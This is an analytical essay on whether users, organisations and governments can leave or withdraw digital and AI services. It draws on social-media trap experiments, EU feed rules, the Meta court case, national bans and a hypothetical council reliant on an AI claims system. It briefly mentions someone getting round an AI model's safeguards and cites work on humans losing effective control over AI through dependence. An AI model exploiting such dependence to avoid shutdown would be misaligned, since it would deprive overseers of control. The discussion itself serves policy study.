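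Testing for preference inversion would also require measuring what people believe and want. Researchers could ask participants to predict their unaided scores, test them, show them the results and offer free retraining. A participant who is surprised by a low score and accepts the retraining was only mistaken about her ability, but one who still insists that she can do the task and declines comes much closer to what the theory describes.

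## Whether users can leave, alone or together

Someone who is still able to pick her own videos, and wants to go back to doing so, may stay on Instagram because her friends plan their weekends there. If she left, she would miss the plans as well as the videos. In the worst case, she is in a collective trap, a market in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether TikTok and Instagram are such traps by offering money to more than 1,000 American college students.

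### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Students would lose nothing by exaggerating in an ordinary survey, so the researchers gave them a reason to answer truthfully. They asked each student how much money she would want for turning off her account for four weeks, and told her that they would later pick an offer at random. She could receive the offer only if it was at least as high as her price. A student who would accept $40 but asked for $60 would therefore miss out on an offer of $50.

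Students named this price twice. The first time, they assumed that everyone else would go on using the app. The second time, they assumed that the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to leave for money. The researchers then asked what a student would pay, or what payment she would want, for all the participants at her university to turn off their accounts together, herself included. Bursztyn and colleagues' *Product market traps in social media* (2026) summarises the published results for people who used each app:

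| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if others also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Students who didn't use the apps were even keener to see them go. Of these, 83 percent would pay something for a campus without TikTok, and 56 percent for one without Instagram. Other people's use of an app can apparently make life worse for those who don't use it.

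The researchers also asked students whether they would prefer a world without the platform. Among users, 57 percent said yes for Instagram but only 33 percent did for TikTok, far below the 60 percent who would pay to be rid of TikTok for a month. Students who said yes also tended to offer more money, so the two measures broadly match on who feels trapped. Because they differ on how many do, the safest estimate is between a third and three-fifths of the users in the experiment.

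Some students may have doubted that a whole campus would stop using the platform. The researchers promised to go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45 percent. In a November 2024 draft of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues report that students who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt probably led the study to underestimate the size of the trap.

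### One student's choice

A student whose answers match the TikTok averages would pay $24 for a month in which nobody on campus uses TikTok. If that month is valued at zero, an ordinary month on TikTok is worth −$24 to her. Leaving while other students stay would make her another $55 worse off.

| | She uses TikTok | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else uses it | −24 | −24 − 55 = −79 |
| Nobody else uses it | | 0 |

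She would most like to be in the bottom row, but she can't get there by herself. As long as the others stay, she gets −24 by staying and −79 by leaving, so she stays too. On a campus of 1,000 students exactly like her, each would sensibly stay, and together they would be $24,000 a month worse off than if the app disappeared. Somebody who knew only that she uses TikTok every day and wants $55 to stop would conclude that it benefits her. Judge Boasberg reasoned in much the same way about Meta's users.

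Agreeing on a date would not be enough to get all the students to leave. Even when their fellow students had offers to leave, TikTok users still wanted an average of $39 to go themselves. This makes the trap similar to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by breaking an agreement that would benefit everybody. The $39 partly reflects what would remain on the app, including strangers' videos and friends at other universities. The share of TikTok users who wanted any payment fell from 92 percent if they left alone to 72 percent if they left with the others, so about one in five would leave for free only in company. The 72 percent would need something that held everyone to the agreement, such as a college rule or a government ban. A rule like that would also bind the 40 percent of TikTok users who weren't willing to pay to get rid of the app.

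Other people's presence is only part of what keeps users on TikTok. Among users who wished it were gone, 40 percent gave the fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, compared with 76 percent for Instagram. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. An addicted user would still have that problem if her friends left, though she might find it easier to solve.

### How far the result extends

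College students live close together and check the same apps, so they may be unusually easy to trap. A retired man who uses Facebook to follow a gardening group has less to fear from missing a day. The participants also chose to take part. Only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and people willing to consider a month away are probably less fond of the apps than those who refuse. The experiment was run in 2023 and covered two platforms and a four-week absence. People who knew an app was gone for good would have more reason to find another way to plan their weekends.

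Elsewhere the evidence is only suggestive. pollytix's *Major Concerns, High Expectations for Policymakers and Europe* (2026) found that many people in Germany view TikTok, X and Instagram critically but still use them intensively. These users could be trapped, or they could dislike the companies but enjoy the products.

The experiment also asked about map apps for comparison. Only 5 percent of students would prefer a world without them, and on average students put a large positive value on their existence. This makes it unlikely that the students were just expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies. It also suggests that handing over decisions doesn't create a collective trap by itself, because map apps choose their users' routes on almost every trip. A driver with a paper map loses little when her neighbours use an app. Shopping agents are probably similar, though that could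 change if shops began to reserve their best prices for agents, since people without one would then face higher prices because others use them.

The trap also gives companies an incentive to make life worse for people who don't have their product, since that can keep users even if the product doesn't improve. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone's messaging app, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, making it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone.

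### Staying on the platform but switching off the algorithm

A user who can't leave Instagram may still be able to change how it orders her feed. This change doesn't require her friends to do anything.

The best-known early test took place during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On both, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. After three months, their political attitudes had not measurably changed. A chronological feed follows a simpler rule, but it doesn't necessarily give a user better information, because it shows whatever her friends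 and pages post.

The experiment on X may explain why switching off did so little, because people's opinions changed when the researchers switched the algorithm on but not when they switched it off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* combines all its questions about policy and current events into one index. Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed. If switching off had the opposite effect, people who left the algorithm should have ended up about 0.12 more liberal than those who kept it. They ended up 0.02 more conservative, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference. The reported P value implies a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, so the data are hard to reconcile with a reversal of 0.12. A shortage of participants can't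 explain the missing effect, because about three times as many people started on the algorithm as on the chronological feed.

The comparison is weaker, though, because it involves two different groups of people. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on for seven weeks and then off again. The people who started on the chronological feed had previously chosen it, and they were somewhat older and better educated. The result held after adjusting for such differences, but the researchers acknowledge that a trait they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

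The strongest evidence of a lasting effect comes from the chronological feeds that the researchers checked at the end of the experiment. These feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts for people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had never switched. The extra posts probably explain only part of the change in opinions, since the share of people who followed any conservative account rose only from 8.0 to 11.7 percent.

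*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* studied users of an Indian video platform after random posts replaced their personalised ones. Those whose feeds changed most spent more time on other apps, and their political attitudes stayed the same. People on that platform rarely follow one another, so they had few friends to lose by going elsewhere. Leaving was easy, but many probably moved to another personalised feed.

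### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

In the European Union, users of the largest platforms have a legal right to choose their feed themselves, whereas researchers assigned the feeds in the experiments. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which means predicting what a person wants from data about them. Article 27 requires a control that users can reach directly and easily to change their choice at any time, and Article 25 bans designs that manipulate them. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2025) tells the public that the choice helps them avoid addictive content.

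The law doesn't say which feed a new user should start with, so someone who does nothing keeps the profiled one. It also doesn't say how good the other feed has to be. According to Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations*, TikTok's alternative replaces the personal "For You" page with videos that are popular nearby and around the world, so a viewer who loves chess and has no interest in dancing may get many dance videos. Facebook and Instagram offer posts in chronological order, which suits people who follow many accounts they like but leaves others with little to look at.

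Platforms must also pay outside firms to audit their compliance every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered the year to June 2024. The auditors mostly checked that the options existed. YouTube's auditors also compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, but did not report how much difference the settings made. TikTok's auditors said they could not tell whether the options had worked throughout the year. The audits didn't examine whether users understood the controls or noticed any effect.

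For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors concluded that the control was "directly and easily accessible". A Dutch court later disagreed.

### The case against Meta

In April 2025 several campaign groups complained about Meta to the Irish regulator, which oversees the company because its European subsidiary is in Dublin. The complaint published by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, concerned an Irish user of Facebook and Instagram. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the main grievance was that Meta didn't prominently display the option of a chronological feed, and that the app went back to the profiled feed after the user closed it.

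Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group that had joined the complaint, then sued Meta in Amsterdam. On October 2, 2025, the district court ordered the company to remember Dutch users' choice of feed when they moved around the app or reopened it, and to offer the choice on the home pages and in the short-video sections where it was missing. Meta had two weeks to comply or it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's view that having to choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy".

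Meta argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch election at the end of that month, and that the changes would be so radical they would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that, under these two arguments together, the order would have expired before Meta had to obey it. Meta told AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, that it fundamentally disagreed with the decision and had already made substantial changes to comply with the law.

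An appeal court gave Meta until the end of 2025 to introduce the new controls, and the company introduced them on January 6, 2026, about three months after the first judgment. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) records that about 4 percent of users would have to wait until mid-March because of bugs. Meta had dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, but only for this appeal, because it intended to contest the finding in a full trial. On March 10 the court upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, while Bits of Freedom had wanted €100 million.

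Bits of Freedom also lost on some points. It had argued that the small arrow beside "For you" on Instagram was too obscure a sign that another feed existed, but the court thought most people would recognise a drop-down menu. It also objected that users who choose the feed without profiling lose important functions. Neither court ruled on the substance of this objection because the group had not attached a legal claim to it.

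Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in May, and the court had not ruled by the end of July. If Meta wins, Dutch users may go back to the version that other Europeans have. The company says the question should be decided by the European Commission, which has not yet explained in detail what Article 27 requires. In July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to properly assess the risks of its addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations.

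Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* describes the new setting as giving users "unprecedented control". The setting does make one part of effective control much easier, because a user's choice now lasts. The case also shows how much work it can take to turn a legal right into a usable setting. A specialist group spent months in court to obtain for one country what the law had already promised to the whole EU.

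### How many people switch

There appear to be no published figures on how many Europeans use the option. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for a contractor to find out, among other things, how often people switch to a feed without profiling. The platforms surely know, since they have to record each user's setting to apply it.

The nearest available figure comes from the United States, where Gauthier and colleagues recruited active X users in 2023. Of these users, 24 percent said they used the chronological feed and 76 percent the default algorithmic one. X showed the two feeds in adjacent tabs, so the figure roughly indicates how many people might choose an alternative that is easy to find. But it is self-reported and comes from a survey panel of regular users, many of whom used X for news, so it would be unwise to assume the same split among people who use TikTok for entertainment.

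China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, go further than Article 38 by requiring services to let users turn off either recommendations based on their personal characteristics or the recommendation service altogether. Data on the share of people in China who use this right would be a helpful comparison, because they have had it for longer and on a wider range of services.

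*Consumer experiences with DSA-related settings and handling problematic content*, a survey of 3,252 people by the German research institute WIK, comes closest to describing what Europeans do. Some respondents had never heard of certain settings, while others deliberately used them. Many who began to change a setting gave up when they expected far-reaching consequences. The findings suggest that many more people would use the settings if everyone knew about them, but the survey doesn't give a rate of use for feed settings.

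### Satisfaction, friction or a poor alternative

Few Europeans seem likely to use the option, because most apps leave it off by default and some have hidden it. If so, a collective trap would be a poor explanation, since people who change their feed keep their accounts and friends. They might prefer the profiled feed, find switching too much trouble, or dislike the alternative.

The first evidence that users are satisfied with these feeds is the time they spend on them. Some users also have little reason to switch. People interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) said they rarely opened the page showing only accounts they followed, because those posts already appeared among the recommendations. They also had other ways to exert control. Twelve participants had stopped using an app or moved to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them. A count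 of opt-outs would not include one man who received so many AI videos after watching a couple that he stayed away until the app showed him fewer.

Polls suggest more discontent. People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender* reports a YouGov survey, commissioned by the campaign, of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland. In it, 61 percent wanted platforms to stop profiling people by default, and only 9 percent opposed the idea. Respondents could easily favour the proposed replacement, a feed based on what users choose to see, without having to set one up. Heavy use of a feed is also an imperfect sign that people are content with it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that posts selected by Twitter's engagement algorithm left readers feeling worse about their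 political opponents than posts in chronological order did.

Friction is the best documented of the three explanations. A court found that Meta's design made people repeat their choice until they tired of it. The DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found poor access to feeds without profiling on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has complained that YouTube's option is counter-intuitive and hard to reach. In 2024 the Finnish innovation fund Sitra published *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, with instructions for eight platforms. The obstacle exists, but nobody has measured how many people it stops. Even an option that was easy to find and use would get little use if few people wanted a chronological feed.

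There is less direct evidence that the alternatives are poor, but the designs make it plausible. A platform that must offer a feed without personalisation has no commercial reason to make it good, since people spend less time on such feeds. If Bits of Freedom is right about the missing functions, someone who rejects profiling on Instagram also has to give up functions unrelated to profiling. Some of the Germans who stopped halfway through changing their settings may have feared losing those functions.

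Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | If people are satisfied | If friction stops them | If the alternative is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious switch that keeps its setting | Few try it | Many switch and stay | Many try it, then go back |
| New users start without profiling, with an easy way to change | Most turn profiling on | Many stay without it | Most turn profiling on |
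| A much better feed without profiling, behind the old menus | Little change | Little change | More people switch and stay |

The second change also needs a comparison with new users who start on the profiled feed. If most people keep whichever feed they first get, neither group's behaviour is much evidence of what it prefers.

Because of the Dutch judgment, Facebook and Instagram have already made the first change in one country, on a known date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of users in both the Netherlands and Belgium had a feed without profiling in December 2025. If the Dutch figure rose to 10 percent in January and was still 9 percent in the summer, while the Belgian figure stayed at 2 percent, friction had been holding back about 7 percent of Dutch users. If the Dutch figure instead fell back to 3 percent by the summer, most users who tried the alternative didn't want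 to keep it. News about the court case might have prompted some Dutch users to switch, but the 4 percent who had to wait for the new controls heard the same news. If Meta chose them more or less at random, comparing them with other Dutch users would remove this problem for the first ten weeks.

A fall from 10 to 3 percent would not show whether people missed the profiled feed or only disliked its replacement. To find out, Meta could offer those who went back a feed that has all the usual functions but lets them choose the topics and the order. Researchers could also use Bursztyn and colleagues' method and ask people how much they would have to be paid to go a month without profiling, first with the present alternative and then with the better one. If the average amount fell from $20 to $2, the poor quality of the present alternative would explain most of why people stay on the profiled feed.

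## Whether organisations and states can withdraw a service

Going without a profiled feed for a month mostly inconveniences the person who does it, whereas an organisation that stops using a system still has to serve everyone who relies on its work. Its decision to stop can therefore be legally simple but very hard to carry out.

### The right to stop and the means to stop

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that an off switch may not be enough, because an organisation can keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, and still have no workable way to do without it.

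A hypothetical town council shows how a service can become hard to withdraw. Its forty officers decide 1,000 housing benefit claims a week, 25 each. The council buys an AI system to decide most of them, under a contract it can cancel at a month's notice. Over the next five years, it doesn't replace officers who retire, which leaves six to handle appeals. It redesigns the claim form to suit the software and stops updating the manual for deciding claims by hand. The rent department builds its own program that relies on the system's output, and landlords get used to an answer within a day.

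The council then discovers that the system wrongly rejects people with irregular earnings. If it cancels the service, its six officers can decide 150 claims a week. The backlog will grow by 850 claims a week, reaching about 22,000 after six months. The council will probably keep the system and ask the supplier to correct it. It has nominal control but little effective control, even though the software has done nothing to prevent cancellation.

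Sienicki and Sienicki name six things that affect whether people can intervene. People must be able to see what the system is doing, trace the harm to a particular part and isolate that part, and they need the authority to act. It also matters how much depends on the system and whether an independent fallback exists. The council has the authority it needs, but too much depends on the system and there is no fallback. Stopping one component may not stop the process around it. If the rent department's program has sent eviction warnings, switching off the benefit system won't recall them.

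The paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't estimate how often organisations end up in this position. It treats the problem as avoidable if organisations maintain fallbacks, retain expertise and rehearse transitions. Several governments have withdrawn digital services in recent years, and the results give some idea of how hard withdrawal is.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that its maker, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train it. The service returned to Italy in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

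In an early study of Italy's ChatGPT block, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent for two working days and then recovered. But this figure counted only software releases, which are rare, by people who listed an employer or other organisation on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Their total activity on the site didn't measurably change.

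The two economists later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a study of more than 36,000 users in Italy and three other countries. They compared the four working days before the block with the four after it and found no significant overall change in output. But Italians' chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from a base of roughly 1.4 percent. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more.

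*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period than those four days. It follows 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, the four weeks it lasted and four weeks afterwards. It estimates that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 percent and the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When access returned, knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6 percent. Novices lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Perhaps beginners can finish their current work without ChatGPT, and even avoid some of its mistakes, but get stuck when they start something new.

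A loss of 6 percent is bearable, but the block was an easy test of whether a service can be withdrawn. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the use of tools for getting around the block jumped. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so no Italian firm had spent five years adapting its staff and procedures, as the council had. The authority used the block to get changes from OpenAI, and Italians went back to ChatGPT as soon as the block ended.

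### TikTok in India and Nepal

India's block on TikTok lasted much longer. In June 2020, after a deadly border clash between Indian and Chinese troops, the government blocked TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, citing privacy and national sovereignty. South China Morning Post's *TikTok may be banned in the US* reports that most Indians supported the move, and that protesters had already called for a boycott of Chinese goods. The government made the block permanent for TikTok and 58 other apps in January 2021, according to S&P Global.

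Users soon had alternatives to TikTok. Instagram began testing Reels, its own short-video feed, in India in July 2020, and YouTube launched Shorts within months. Indian companies also released copies of TikTok, but Time's *What Happened When India Banned TikTok* reports that most of them shut down. India became the biggest market for both American services, with almost 500 million monthly users on YouTube and 362 million on Instagram.

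India's TikTok ban hurt people who made videos more than people who watched them. The Star's *India's influencers still struggle years after TikTok ban* (2024) describes Sahil Kumar, a choreographer who had become famous on TikTok for folk dances. He and many others moved to American platforms, but few regained their former following. Time reports that TikTok's largely rural culture gave way to a more top-down world of influencers.

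The Indian government succeeded in removing Chinese companies. Under pressure from an Indian ministry, control over what viewers watched passed from a Chinese company to American ones. But viewers who had let TikTok's recommender choose their videos now let Instagram's choose them, and made no more of the decisions themselves.

An experiment on a proposed American ban of TikTok helps to explain why users move so readily. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people value other social apps substantially more if everyone leaves TikTok at once than if they leave alone. A ban moves their friends and favourite creators to the other apps too, so it removes much of what keeps individuals on the banned app and strengthens its closest competitors.

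Nepal blocked TikTok in November 2023 and let it return the following August. *Regulating Social Media* (2025) surveyed users, many of whom said that Facebook and Instagram had filled much the same role. Some thought small creators had lost their place online. Among the features people missed was TikTok's recommendation system, which had chosen videos for them.

### Australia's under-16s

The American students who wished TikTok would disappear needed a rule that made everyone leave together. Australia has come closest to testing one. Since December 10, 2025, it has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts, with no penalties for children or parents.

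The companies had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by March 2026, according to Social Media Today. Meta alone counted 1,536,000 in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But 4.7 million is more than twice the number of Australians aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts were probably duplicates or inactive.

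Surveys of children show a smaller change. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the official evaluation, found that 52.4 percent of those aged 10 to 15 held an account on a restricted platform just before the law took effect and 42.1 percent did three months later. Few of the children who still had an account had needed technical tricks to keep it, and half said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. About 37 percent had given their age as 16 or over, and 18 percent said the platform had estimated it wrongly.

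Other researchers found even less effect. Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds* describes a survey of 408 adolescents in New South Wales, in which more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using the platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes another study, in which 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 had kept or created at least one account by July 2026. They spent about as much time on social media as a similar group had in 2024.

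*Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that about 25 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds were adhering to the ban after four months, but only about 5 percent two months later. Teenagers said they would stay off the platforms only once two-thirds of their peers had, and they saw those who adhered as less popular. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Bans Fail*, concluded that the more influential teenagers were staying on the platforms.

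A simple model with invented numbers shows how adherence can collapse in this way. Suppose that out of 100 teenagers, 5 will stay off the platforms whatever the others do, 10 will if at least 20 of the 100 do, 65 will if at least 67 do, and 20 never will. If the ban starts with 25 teenagers off the platforms, only 15 are willing to stay off. That is too few for the 10 who need at least 20, so they return too, leaving 5. If enforcement instead gets 70 off at the start, 80 are willing to stay off, and the ban largely sustains itself. In this model, whether the ban lasts depends on how many teenagers it reaches in its first weeks.

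The official evaluation contains signs that attitudes were shifting. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43 to 36 percent, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. But these answers date from March and April, before adherence fell. Parental support for the law stayed at about 68 percent.

Children also spent more time on messaging services and online games, and more of them used Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as restricted. A third of parents whose children had recently used social media didn't know about it, up from 23 percent before the law. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that the government wanted tougher enforcement, so the first year may not be the best guide to what the law can do.

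### Nineteen days without two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it can't check its users' nationality on that scale. A report from Amazon that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards apparently prompted the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary because officials had set no threshold for what makes a model too dangerous.

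The department lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and customers got the models back the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Until then, customers could use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. Lawfare reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

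The order shows that a government can very quickly remove an AI model from use worldwide if one company runs it on computers within that government's reach. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* notes that users abroad can access such a model but never have a copy of it. No government could recall a model that people had already downloaded. The power was also imprecise, since officials who wanted to exclude foreigners also excluded Americans.

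The shutdown was an even easier test of dependence than Italy's. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the order came three days after launch, so customers had no time to prepare for it but also very little time to build anything on the models. The government still had a reason to end the shutdown quickly. According to Lawfare, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. A state may therefore hesitate to withdraw a service because its economy depends on the supplier's success, even when users could manage without the product.

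The shutdown led to a framework for powerful new models, which the administration reportedly completed in August. The administration calls the framework voluntary and has not published it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only, and an October article in Lawfare also described it as licensing in practice.

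### When the cloud failed

Governments choose when to withdraw a service, but an outage can reveal dependence that nobody planned for. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage, disrupted Snapchat, the messaging app Signal, several British banks and the British tax authority's website.

By Amazon's account, the trouble began in Virginia when two automated processes that maintain a database service's internet addresses interfered with each other and left an address blank. The automation couldn't repair the mistake, so engineers corrected it by hand in under three hours. By then the system that starts new virtual computers had fallen too far behind to catch up. Amazon had no established procedure for that situation, and full recovery took more than fourteen hours from the first fault. The company then switched off the faulty automation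 worldwide until it could fix it.

Amazon's engineers could make that decision because they still knew how to do the work, but its customers mostly had to wait. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said a service like hers had little real choice of supplier because only a few companies own infrastructure on the necessary scale.

A one-day outage is an imperfect guide to how disruptive leaving Amazon would be. An outage is worse than a planned departure in that it hits everyone without warning. But people tolerate a day without their bank's app because they expect it back tomorrow, and they would not tolerate a year without it.

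### Why some withdrawals lasted

| Withdrawal | What people could use instead | Who had to carry it out | Notice | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Copilot, tools to evade the block | One company | Almost none | Changes to the service |
| TikTok in India | Reels and Shorts within months | App stores and internet providers | Almost none | The company's absence |
| Under-16s' accounts in Australia | Accounts that platforms missed, messaging, games | Ten or more platforms, for each child | About a year | A modest fall in accounts, so far |
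| Two Anthropic models | Older and rival models | One company | None | Government review of new models |

Close substitutes made every one of these withdrawals easier to bear. They also meant that India's ban did not lead people to choose more of their own videos. Good substitutes help a government that wants to get rid of a supplier, but they are a problem if it wants people to delegate less.

Enforcement was simplest where one authority could act against one company or block one app. Australia also has a single regulator, but it has to rely on many platforms to work out each user's age, and platforms that do this well lose users. Only the courts can settle which services the law covers.

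Public support helped in India, where the people who lost the app largely agreed with the reason for removing it. In Australia, most parents approved of the law, but it depends on teenagers' cooperation, and the official evaluation has not yet measured whether they support it.

Time to prepare made less difference than one might expect. Australia's parliament passed its law a year before it took effect, and the regulator sent out guidance months ahead, yet India achieved more overnight. Notice probably matters much more to an organisation like the council, which has to train people, than to someone who only has to open another app. These four cases can't separate the influences, though, because the governments also had very different aims.

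### Replacing a system gradually

Organisations can also leave a supplier slowly, which is a better test of whether dependence is permanent. Munich decided in 2003 to replace Microsoft Windows with the free system Linux, and moved about 15,000 computers over the following decade. In 2017 its council voted to go back to Windows. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has had more success with a similar plan, and in October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's software to free alternatives.

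Both governments eventually showed they could replace the software, and Munich's reversal was partly a political choice. This counts against the strongest form of the irreversible entanglement that Hendrycks and colleagues predict. But officials who change their email program still write the emails themselves, whereas the council would have to replace the software that makes its decisions and also find people to do the work of those who used to make them.

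### Measures that keep withdrawal possible

The council could have kept twenty officers instead of six, which would have cost another £630,000 a year at £45,000 each. If it had to switch off the system, the officers could decide 500 claims a week, enough to deal with the urgent half while they trained newcomers. They would also need to decide some claims by hand in normal times to keep their skills. In a year when nothing went wrong, a finance director would see £630,000 spent on work that software could do.

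A fallback also has to work when it is needed. Netflix, which runs on Amazon's computers, regularly rehearses losing an entire region by moving that region's users to others. When the same database service in Virginia failed in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited these exercises. That is good evidence that rehearsal works against outages, although it comes from the company itself. Netflix has to pay for spare capacity, and a rehearsal can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. The exercises also only move users between Amazon's regions, so they wouldn't help much if Netflix had to leave Amazon.

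A second supplier would help with that, provided it is truly separate. Suppose each of two suppliers is down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. But if half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud company they both use, they are down together for at least 44 hours. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards which look separate can fail together, so their number is a poor guide to how well they protect a service. The council would also have to pay for two contracts, keep its forms compatible with both systems and send each supplier enough work to know that it can cope.

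Data portability makes changing suppliers cheaper. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers move their data and applications to a competitor, and from January 2027 they may no longer charge for switching. The best evidence that such rules work comes from toll-free telephone numbers. In 1993 American businesses gained the right to keep theirs when they changed carrier, and the economist Brian Viard showed in 2007 that AT&T then lowered its prices. Even customers who stayed could benefit, because AT&T knew they could leave. But an AI service is harder to replace than a phone carrier, because a phone number works the same way on any network. The council can export five years of decisions, but another company's system may decide the same claims differently, and the exported records don't include the judgment of the officers who retired.

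If approval expired every two years, the system would end unless the council voted to continue it, perhaps after a week of deciding claims without it. In a roughly similar case, the US Congress set an expiry date for Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the government to collect business records, and renewed it several times before letting it lapse in 2020. Expiry dates can therefore end a power that officials have come to rely on, but renewal easily becomes routine. Without a fallback, the vote would give the council little real choice, because rejecting renewal would leave 850 claims a week unpaid.

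### One service or a whole technology

All these governments removed one product, or one group of users, and left similar products on the market. Users who lose a product this way lose only the difference in value between it and the next best alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant is worth 100 a month to a firm, a competitor's is worth 94, and working without any assistant is worth 40. The firm loses 6 a month if the first assistant is banned and 60 if all of them are. Someone who saw only the first ban would wrongly conclude that the firm hardly depended on AI.

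The gap between those two figures is likely to grow. As staff lose practice and procedures change, the value of working without any assistant might fall from 40 to 10, while the competitor's product keeps up with the first assistant. Banning one assistant would still reduce the value by about 6, so repeated tests of this kind would show no change even as the firm became more dependent on the technology. Italy's programmers were probably near the start of this process in 2023.

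One advantage of withdrawing a whole technology is that no firm in the country would lose customers to a local rival that kept it. But foreign rivals would keep it, and so would anyone who had already downloaded a model.

Nepal came closer than most countries to withdrawing a whole class of services. On September 4, 2025, its government ordered 26 platforms that had not registered with it to be blocked, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. Young people were already angry about corruption, and protests broke out four days later. Police killed 19 people that day. The government lifted the block that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. TikTok, which had registered after an earlier ban, stayed available throughout.
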